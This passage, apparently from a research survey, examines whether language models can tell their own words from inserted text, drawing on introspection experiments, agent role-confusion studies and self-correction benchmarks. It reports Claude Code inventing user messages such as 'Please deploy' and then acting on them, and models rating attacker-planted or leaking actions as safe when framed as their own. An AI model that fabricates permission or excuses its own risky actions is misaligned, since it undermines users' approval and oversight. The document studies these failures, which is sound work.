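$$a_i \leftarrow a_i + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

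The strength $\alpha$ ranged from 1 to 16, and the words in the transcript stayed the same. Unlike the vector Ackerman and Panickssery used to make Llama claim it had written any text, this one has no obvious connection with authorship. It only makes the model's state at the painting sentence more like its state when it is about to discuss bread.

With the vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 said more often that it had meant the word. In Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), it justified "bread" by claiming to have been thinking of a short story in which the word follows a line about a crooked painting. It then called its explanation odd and backed away from it.

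Anthropic's "retroactive" injection happens after the user asks the second question. The model then processes the conversation, which already contains the inserted word "bread", and the software adds the vector as the model reaches the painting sentence. The model did not produce that word, whether or not the vector was added.

Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, with Claude Sonnet 4 judging whether each reply disowned the word. He used several controls:

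- He added the vector for an unrelated word, in case any disturbance would make the model accept "bread". The matching vector reduced the apologies more.
- He added the matching vector to the user's follow-up question instead of the painting sentence. This had no similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the reply.
- He asked the model to repeat the painting sentence, to make sure the vector had not simply overwritten it.

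The experiment covered nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, and versions of them trained to avoid refusals. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest drop in apologies, and many of the others showed a smaller one. The paper plots these rates but does not give the numbers. The figure of about 20% that it reports for Opus 4.1 comes from a different task, in which the model had to detect and name an injected concept.

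No condition used a word that the model had chosen itself, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a model separates its own words from inserted ones. The vector may also have changed what the model took the painting sentence to be about. A model that can repeat the sentence correctly might still associate it with bread, so "bread" would seem a reasonable answer when the model reread it. The results show that the model's answer depends on its earlier activations as well as on the visible words, but those activations don't necessarily contain a plan.

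Lindsey suggests that certain attention heads compare the word in the reply with the word the model had been about to produce. If a token's query represented the word in the reply and an earlier token's key represented the word the model had been about to produce, the product of the query and key in the attention formula would be large when the two words matched. Anthropic describes this mechanism as speculative.

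### Swapping the stored state of the question

Asvin G. and Lindsey studied whole topics instead of single words, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They first checked whether the topic is settled before the model starts to write. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", at a temperature of 1. For every prompt, the post-trained model's answers covered fewer topics than the base model's, and a larger share were about the most common topic. Because each answer was sampled independently, this suggests that the prompt largely settles the topic before the first word.

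The researchers paired each open prompt with a prompt that named a topic and had the same number of tokens, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". Because the lengths matched, they could run the model on the haggis prompt, copy the keys and values at the user's tokens, and replace the open prompt's entries with them, without changing the visible conversation. They told the model to answer the question and then say whether someone had inserted the beginning of its answer.

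In one version of the experiment, the model answered the open prompt freely and correctly reported no insertion. When the researchers swapped in the entries from the haggis prompt, the model said that someone had inserted the opening of its answer, although it had written every word. The swap produced this false report in all eight domains for at least one timing, and in five domains when the researchers made it at the first generated token.

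The opposite version started with a real insertion, such as "Haggis is" after the open food prompt. In five domains (food, sport, chemical elements, art forms and technology), short insertions like this reliably triggered detection, with the model giving the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When the researchers swapped in the entries from the matching prompt, so that the stored request in the food example was for haggis, the probability fell to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 in the other four domains.

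The verdict also changed when the researchers made the swap after the answer was complete, just as the model began its analysis with words such as "Now let me". If the model had settled on a verdict while processing the answer and merely repeated it later, this swap should have had no effect. The model therefore seems to make the comparison when it needs it for its report. This may be one reason models so rarely mention inserted text when nobody asks.

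Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested whether the verdict depended on the model's internal record of surprise, which affects how certain it is about the next word. At each layer, they computed the attention output with the original and the swapped entries, and split the difference into two parts:

$$\Delta o = \Delta o_{\text{surprise}} + \Delta o_{\text{rest}}$$

The first part lies in the directions they had linked to surprise and entropy. Adding only that part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the rest had the full effect of the swap. So a model can become more uncertain after someone else's words without that increase affecting its verdict about who wrote them.

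The researchers interpret the stored entries as holding the model's intended topic, but the entries from "Describe haggis" also record the user's request for haggis. A stranger who saw that request followed by an essay on pizza would suspect something was wrong without knowing what the assistant had planned to say. Similarly, "Haggis is" is a natural opening after "Describe haggis" but an abrupt one after "Think of a food". In a published transcript with a similar open prompt, Llama instead begins, "The concept I've chosen to explain is".

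The swap therefore shows that the verdict depends on how well the answer matches what is stored at the question, but it doesn't separate the model's plan from the user's request. Lindsey's experiment with single words separates the two better, because the model could still read the original sentence. The swap has the advantage of using states the model computes in ordinary operation instead of an artificial vector, but it involved only one model and a handful of prompts.

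The model's explanations are a poor guide to how it reaches its verdicts. In another published transcript, Llama correctly flags an answer about a deep blue colour, with the explanation that the first sentence seems "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". If its verdicts depend on comparing the answer with the question, this explanation is at best incomplete.

### Why a good fit doesn't prove authorship

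A comparison with what the model would have said can be useful without recording what happened. We can write a simplified version as a rule. The model disowns a text $x$ if its probability, given the conversation $c$ before it, is below some threshold $\tau$:

$$P(x \mid c) < \tau$$

The real comparison probably concerns topics and meanings more than exact probabilities, since the verdict in the swap experiment didn't depend on the surprise directions. But the rule shows what kinds of mistakes to expect. In the egg example, the model gave "six" a probability of 0.5, "seven" 0.3, "five" 0.19 and "eleven" 0.01. With a threshold of 0.05, the rule gives these verdicts:

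| Minutes in the reply | Who supplied the number | Verdict | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| six | the model | mine | yes |
| eleven | the model, by an unlikely draw | not mine | no |
| seven | the developer | mine | no |
| eleven | the developer | not mine | yes |

The rule would flag every "eleven" the developer typed as text the model didn't write, but not the "seven"s the developer typed. If the software sampled from the full distribution, the rule would also wrongly flag about one in a hundred of the model's own replies.

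Other experiments have found both kinds of mistake. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 missed nearly all insertions in its own style, and Asvin G. found that Llama disowned its own output at high temperatures. A check on fit would produce both results, but neither shows that these models used the same comparison as in the swap experiment.

Even if a model got better at checking whether a sentence fits its expectations, it would not be remembering that it wrote the sentence. Those expectations depend only on the tokens and the weights, so a fresh copy that had never taken part in the conversation would accept and disown the same sentences.

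So when the cooking assistant says "I did not write that", it may mean "I would not have written that." This is good evidence of an edit when the model rarely departs from its usual answer and the developer's text differs sharply from that answer, but weak evidence when several answers are reasonable.

### Is the report introspection?

Researchers agree that a model's internal state affects what it says about itself, but disagree about when such a report counts as introspection, partly because they define the term differently. Comsa and Shanahan proposed in 2025 that a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state of the model and that state helped to cause the report. By this definition, a model that disowns "bread" because it had been about to say another word could be introspecting, if its report accurately describes that expectation.

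Song and colleagues argued in the same year that this definition is too broad, because it includes what a model learns about itself by reading its own transcript, which any other reader could learn too. They require privileged access, meaning the model must learn about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less.

Disowning "bread" after a sentence about a painting is poor evidence of privileged access, because an outsider can see the mismatch too. The open prompts are a better test. An outsider who hasn't studied Llama can't tell which food it would choose, so Llama's own expectations could give it an advantage. Testing this would require giving other models the same transcripts and checking whether Llama judges its own answers better than they do. Asvin G. and Lindsey report no such comparison for the explicit verdicts.

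The model's advantage is that it can find out what it would say with little computation. It has no extra information, since an outsider with a copy of the weights could calculate everything in the cache. The definition that Song and colleagues prefer allows for this advantage by comparing how much computation the model and the outsider need.

Binder and colleagues provided evidence for such an advantage in 2024. They fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from examples. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did. A model needs a similar ability to disown text, since it has to estimate what it would have written.

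Song and colleagues reply that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. In their experiments on knowledge of language, models had no further advantage in predicting themselves once this similarity was taken into account. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves best, and he thinks this is because they have access to their own learned concepts. But he calls this self-modelling, because a model can predict its behaviour in an imagined situation without being aware of its current state.

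Lindsey sets four requirements for introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must run inside the network instead of through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it. Having an impulse to say "bread" and then saying it would not be enough. His strongest evidence is that changing only the earlier activations led to different answers for the same transcript, which inference from the words alone can't explain. He acknowledges that his experiments test the last requirement only indirectly.

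Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think the case for introspection is weakest on this last requirement. Everything a language model does depends on its hidden states, even judging whether a film review is positive, which nobody calls introspection. They describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule could reliably detect tampering without representing anything about the system's own thinking.

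Singh and colleagues studied another of Lindsey's tasks, in which researchers inject a concept into the model's activations and ask whether it detects an injected thought. Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations.

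Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could tell injected trials from normal ones, but they often classified the obsession prompts as injections too. When Singh and colleagues offered a separate answer for manipulation through text, Llama still chose injection disproportionately and Qwen mostly said nothing had happened. They conclude that "someone injected a thought" may mean only that something is unusual. They don't claim that models lack introspection, and they expect training could teach models to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

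The same problem affects tests with inserted text. If all the insertions are odd and all the genuine replies are ordinary, a model that detects oddness will seem to detect authorship. A better test would include insertions that fit the context and genuine replies that don't, as with the developer's "seven" and the model's own "eleven".

Lederman and Mahowald are more favourable to introspection in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), although both co-wrote the paper that argued introspection requires privileged access. They repeated the injection task with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of usable trials and Llama in 32%. Neither model reported one in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

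The models were much worse at naming the concept, succeeding at most 14% and 13% of the time. Three quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a model can detect that something is wrong without knowing what, and then makes up the content. They compare this to the way people invent explanations for their own behaviour, which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described.

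The control questions weaken the result somewhat. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had been injected as to say that it had been injected itself. Even at one of the more convincing settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. But at such settings it reported an injection in itself more often than it gave any of the false answers.

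In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the assistant's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the concept word, such as "Bread". Without an injection, neither model ever reported an injected thought, so a strange word in the assistant's turn was not enough to trigger a report. This is hard to explain if the models call anything unusual an injection, as Singh and colleagues' results might suggest. But Lederman and Mahowald asked the models about thoughts, not about the word, so the models may have noticed the insertion without treating it as an answer to the question.

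A general alarm for unusual states also can't explain Lindsey's result with "bread". Adding the matching vector made the model less likely to disown the word, but if the model relied on such an alarm, an extra disturbance should make it more likely to do so. The comparison must therefore depend on content, although the model need not be able to name that content. Attention can match a query with a key even if the model can't identify what either represents.

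Disowning inserted words and detecting injected thoughts may use different parts of the network. In Opus 4.1, injecting a thought had the strongest effect on the model's apologies for inserted words slightly past the middle of the network. The model detected injected thoughts best when they were injected about two thirds of the way through, where injection had no effect on the apologies. A model could therefore rely on a vague signal that something is wrong for one task and on comparing content for the other.

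*Latent Introspection* (2026) asked models about a concept that researchers injected into an earlier part of the conversation. As Lederman and Mahowald describe the result, after the injection stopped, the KV cache still held enough information for the models to pick the concept from a list. They argue that this doesn't establish recognition, because the leftover traces may just make the concept more likely to come up. The same doubt applies to a stored plan, which can influence an answer without the model recognising it as a plan.

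No experiment so far shows that models represent their plans as their own, so whether they introspect in the strict sense remains open. But answering that question would not establish who wrote the text. Singh and colleagues point out that a system could monitor the content of its states accurately without knowing where they came from, and could detect their source from a telltale sign without monitoring itself at all. Even with perfect insight into its plan, the cooking assistant would know only that it had been about to say six minutes, not who typed eleven.

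### How people recognise their own thoughts and actions

People also have to work out where their memories come from. Psychologists call this source monitoring, and the standard account is a 1993 review by Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay. On their account, people infer a memory's source from its qualities, such as how much they can recall of the sights, the place and their own thinking at the time, because memories don't usually carry a label that names their source. A memory is more likely to come from a real event if it is rich in sights and sounds, and from something the person imagined or worked out if it includes mental effort. The inference can go wrong, for example when someone remembers a vividly imagined event as real.

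A model that judges authorship by how well the text fits what it would write is also inferring the source from imperfect clues. A cook who wonders whether she told a guest "six minutes" may conclude that she did because she always says six. But she may also remember deciding what to say, and her memory would be different if the guest had said it. An ordinary transformer has no such difference to use, because it ends up in the same state whether it wrote a sentence or read it.

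Unlike the cook, who may have forgotten her exact words, the model has the whole text in its context window, but it has no reliable record of how the words got there.

Human movement is a closer comparison. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to areas that process the senses. These areas use the copy to predict what the movement will feel or look like, and discount the sensations they predicted. The world seems to stay still when we move our eyes, but it appears to jump when we gently push one eye through the eyelid with a finger. The same mechanism helps explain why it is hard to tickle yourself.

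Like the brain, a language model compares its predictions with what arrives. The brain has a copy of a motor command only when it has issued one, so the copy is evidence that the person is acting. But the model predicts every writer's words, so a correct prediction may show only that another writer was predictable.

The model also makes its prediction before the sampling software chooses a token, whereas the brain's copy reflects a choice already made. To give the model a similar copy, the software would have to mark each token it draws, for example with the source marking described earlier.

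## What happens when text is credited to the wrong speaker?

A model that credits its own words to the user may take them as permission to act. A model is also less likely to correct a mistake it reads as part of its own turn than the same mistake in the user's turn. The clearest examples of the first problem come from Claude Code users.

In January 2026, the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code to preview an article and point out the five worst typos or errors. As he describes in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), Claude found five and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." Claude, which Dwyer often ran without the usual requests for approval, then published the article with the typos. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" and fixed the typos.

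In another session, Claude failed to find some flights and asked Dwyer whether it should search again. It then answered its own question as Dwyer, writing "That's enough, thanks!" and saying he would check the Paris route himself.

Edward James Young and a colleague saw something similar while Claude Code was monitoring training runs in a loop. Young reports in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* that between checks, Claude sometimes wrote a message beginning with "Human:" and acted on it, in some cases changing how it monitored the runs. This happened with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. In a reply, another user described a case in March where Opus 4.6 asked whether to save some changes and then wrote, "Yes, please commit." When the user said they hadn't typed that, Claude agreed and made no changes, rather than insisting as it did with Dwyer.

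A later report, *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, concerns Cursor, a coding application from a different company. In it, a user of Opus 4.7 describes "Human:" blocks and messages such as "I choose B" (in Chinese) that they had never sent.

These are all user reports, and they don't show how often the problem occurs. Dwyer suspects that people notice it only when Claude gives itself permission to do something bad.

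Anthropic published an account of faults in Claude Code in April 2026, after complaints about declining quality. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) summarises these as three faults in the application rather than in the models. One fault made Claude forgetful and repetitive by repeatedly deleting its earlier reasoning. Anthropic explains that Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen to do something. This fault can't explain Dwyer's first cases, because it was introduced on 26 March, two months after them.

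### How a model can write the user's turn

After asking Dwyer whether to search again, Claude should have produced a stop token. Suppose it gave that token a probability of 0.9999. About once in 10,000 times, the software would draw a different token and the turn would continue. The model may then write the user's reply, because answers often follow questions and pretraining taught it to write both sides of a dialogue. It can also write "Human:" first, since that label is ordinary text rather than a reserved token. Once "Please deploy" is in the context window, a likely continuation is a command that deploys the article.

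If the chance of missing the stop token is $p$ on each turn, the chance of at least one miss in $n$ turns is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.0001$, this is about 10% over 1,000 turns. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a rare failure could become noticeable in a long monitoring loop.

When a model invents a user message without closing its own turn, the message still has the assistant's label, but the model could later credit it to the user. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, role probes still classified users' messages mostly as user text when the messages had a different label.

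*AuditBench* (2026), a study of methods for finding hidden behaviours in models, gives direct evidence that training can cause a model to write the user's turns. The researchers scanned 11,060 transcripts and found that some of their models continued past the end of a turn and added a user's reply, often a reaction to what the model had just written. These models were trained with KTO, a form of preference training, on data in which some replies marked as good contained a user's turn. A test for this behaviour flagged 66.3% of responses from the worst model. After the researchers corrected the data, the test flagged 0.6%, all of them false alarms. A model can therefore invent user turns even when the application labels every turn correctly, though this doesn't show that Claude's training data has the same fault.

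### How an application could mislabel a message

Claude Code has to label the user's messages, Claude's reasoning, tool results, and messages to and from subagents, which are extra model instances that do part of a task. If it mislabeled "Please deploy" from Claude's reasoning as a user message, Claude would receive the same tokens as if Dwyer had typed it, and would be reading the transcript correctly when it said "that was your message".

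Raw logs could distinguish these explanations if they contained both the model's output from each call and the next request the application sent:

| What went wrong | Model's output | Next request |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote a user's turn inside its reply | contains "Please deploy" in the reply | has those words under the assistant label |
| The application mislabelled the model's reasoning | contains "Please deploy" in the reasoning | has those words under the user label |
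| The application delivered a message from another session | doesn't contain those words | has those words under the user label |

If the invented instruction and the command to deploy were in the same output, mislabelling could not have caused the deployment, because the application had no chance to relabel anything between them. Mislabelling could still explain why Claude later blamed the user.

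Screenshots show only what the application displayed, so they don't prove who wrote a message. In the March transcript, the approval "Yes, please commit" has the same bullet symbol as Claude's output, and the user's real reply has a different one. This suggests that the application did not treat the approval as user input. But a notice that a subagent had finished also has the same bullet, so the symbol doesn't prove that Claude wrote the approval.

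### Which explanation fits the reports?

In *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer blames the application, arguing that it somehow labels Claude's internal messages as the user's. This would explain why Claude is so sure that the user said them. He also saw the problem several times in one day and then not again for months, which might point to a fault that came and went with software updates.

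Claude's confidence is weak evidence, because models can be confident and wrong about who wrote something, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was when it claimed to have written Claude's bug fix. The timing of the cases is also ambiguous, since a change to the model or its instructions could produce a similar cluster.

In an update, Dwyer acknowledges that several readers doubted his explanation. People had reported similar problems with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website, often when a conversation had nearly filled the context window. The Cursor report also suggests that the fault isn't specific to Claude Code. But that user saw repeated notices that the previous response had been interrupted, which read like text from an application, so Cursor's software may have contributed.

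The "Human:" headers and the spread across applications make it more likely that the models wrote most of these turns themselves. Some cases could still have a different cause, or two causes at once. For instance, an application might insert a notice where the user's answer should be, and the model might then write the missing answer itself.

One reader of Young's post worried that a model could learn to invent permission. If a user seems to have said that skipping a test is fine, the model can skip it without disobeying anyone. The reports don't show that this happened, and the invented message in Dwyer's flight search told Claude to stop rather than do more.

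### When agents take over each other's roles

Two language models in conversation can also confuse their roles. *CAMEL* (2023) describes an early system in which one agent played a user who gave instructions and another played an assistant who carried them out. In one example, the user was a stock trader and the assistant was a Python programmer. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) reproduces the assistant's prompt, which included the instructions "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!"

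*Under the Surface* (2024) looked for such flips by searching for messages with the wrong word. The user's messages were supposed to contain "Instruction:" and the assistant's "Solution:". This method is easy to run but would miss an agent that used the right word while pursuing the other agent's goals.

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) studied that subtler failure in *Echoing*. They had a customer agent negotiate with a seller agent over a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. Each agent had private goals and tools and saw only the other's messages. In one conversation, the customer agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

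The team tested 22 customer configurations, each against three sellers, in more than 2,500 conversations. GPT-4o judged whether either agent in each completed conversation had taken on the other's identity. People also reviewed a sample of 150 conversations, and GPT-4o agreed with them 91.1% of the time.

Rates ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rates, from 64% to 73% across all three settings, while GPT-5 stayed between 2% and 10%. GPT-4o's rate was 58% for cars but only 17% for supplies. Models that reasoned before answering did only slightly better, averaging 32.8% compared with 37.7% for those that didn't, and more reasoning effort made no difference. The problem typically appeared around the agent's seventh or eighth turn. About 93% of all conversations still ended in a deal, so a developer who checked only for completed deals would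 have missed the problem.

Customer agents failed more often than seller agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may favour the company's side of such conversations. An assistant normally serves a customer, so a model playing the customer is in a role that its post-training rarely covers. The gap would also fit a model confusing label with style, because the seller's messages arrive as input but sound like an assistant's. However, the study measured only behaviour, and an agent could know who had said what and still drift towards the other agent's manner or goals.

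Telling the customer agent that it represented only the customer's interests did not solve the problem. When the researchers required every message to include a field stating the agent's role, the rate fell to about 9%. But they tested this only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, not on Gemini models, so the 9% shouldn't be compared with the overall maximum of 70%. Reminding agents of their identity every few turns disrupted the conversations.

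In medical consultations between a doctor agent and a patient agent, most models never swapped roles, perhaps because the two roles are so distinct. But Llama-3.1-8B swapped roles at a rate of 30%, compared with 11.5% in the sales conversations.

Tests of who said what often use audio. *M3-SLU* (2025) has 12,873 recorded segments and includes questions about whether the same person made two statements. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) argues that earlier audio tests mix speaker attribution with other skills, and tests attribution separately. *MP-Bench* (2026) limits its conversations to four participants because larger groups introduce long-context memory failures. These tests require a model to tell voices apart, so they provide little evidence about text conversations in which every message already has a label.

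### The same error in two places

Crediting text to the wrong speaker can also affect whether a model corrects it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, and checked whether the model went on to reach the right answer. To measure the gap, Tsui defined a "blind spot":

$$B = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{same error in the user's message})}$$

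A blind spot of 0 means that the model recovers equally well in both cases, and 1 means that it never recovers from errors in its own turn. Across 14 open models that did not reason before answering, the average was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Average accuracy on the three sets of questions was:

| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" |
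|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School maths | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder maths | 62% | 20% | 50% |

The models could often have corrected the error but didn't. Someone else had supplied the error, so this doesn't show that they protect their own work. The two conditions also differ in the error's position in the turn as well as its speaker. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply and can begin by disagreeing, whereas in the model's own turn the sentence is already complete and the easiest continuation is to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate role from position, and limits the claim to conversational role rather than authorship.

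Training seems to explain much of the gap. In several common datasets for supervised fine-tuning, the typical example contains no words that might introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two datasets of reasoning text, the median number of such words per example is 30 in one and 170 in the other. After Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning examples, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Models already trained to reason had little or no blind spot.

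Tsui also found a direction in the activations that distinguishes errors in the model's turn from errors in the user's message. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards the "user's message" side raised its accuracy on school maths from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random push of the same size had no effect. With a stronger push, the model sometimes produced the assistant's label before correcting the error, as though it were starting a reply to a user. "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it must work another way.

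Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. In the rest, they may have lacked the knowledge to find the mistake, so the 64.5% figure doesn't measure how often models overlook their own fixable errors.

### Rating one's own actions

A model may also be too lenient when someone directly asks it to check its work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code changes and other actions for correctness or risk. As a baseline, they put the action in a user message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, they put it in an earlier assistant turn or in the same reply as the rating. Unlike in the research on self-preference, they kept the action the same and changed only where it appeared.

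When GPT-5 rated its own fixes for software bugs, its baseline ratings separated working fixes from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the fix was in an earlier assistant turn and 0.89 when it was in the same reply. The chance that a broken fix would outrank a working one therefore rose from about 1% to about 8% and 11%, respectively, because ratings rose more for broken fixes than for working ones.

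The bias also affected safety judgments. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a code change that followed an attacker's planted instructions. In a simulation about leaking confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias, although reasoning models did well on Tsui's test. A habit of rechecking answers helps on that test, but it may not make a model a stricter judge when asked for a rating.

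### Is it the label or the format?

Telling a model that it wrote something had little effect on its ratings in Khullar and colleagues' study. When they kept the code in a user message and changed only the stated author, average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. This is compatible with Chae and colleagues' finding that the label "your own" raised scores slightly.

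Placing code in the assistant's turn had a larger effect, mostly when the model had written that code. When one model rated another's code, the bias often disappeared, which suggests that it did not come from follow-up questions making models lenient in general. Results were less consistent on other tasks. Seven of the ten models rated essays they had not written as more harmful when the essays appeared as their own. In simulated computer tasks, models sometimes underestimated the risk of actions they had not chosen.

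The models don't need a memory of writing the code to show this bias. In the version with an earlier turn, the researchers pasted the saved code back into the conversation, so the model could rely only on the tokens. The bias may come from the combination of the code's familiar wording and its place in the assistant's turn. The model also answered in a new turn, so reluctance to interrupt a reply can't be the only cause of the bias, though it could still explain Tsui's result.

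*The Self-Correction Illusion* gives further evidence that the label matters. It moved an identical false claim from the agent's own reasoning to a user message, a tool result or a block of stored memory. This raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points across 12 combinations of model and task, and the increase was statistically significant in ten of the 12. The most effective label was stored memory in most of the maths tests, but a user message for logical deduction. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend only on whether the claim seems to be the model's own, because then the labels should have worked about equally well.

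Khullar and colleagues recommend moving an action into a new conversation before asking a model to check it. This takes more computation than asking a follow-up question, because the software can't reuse the original conversation's KV cache. They also warn against testing such a check only on actions that other models or people produced, because the bias may appear only when the model rates its own actions.
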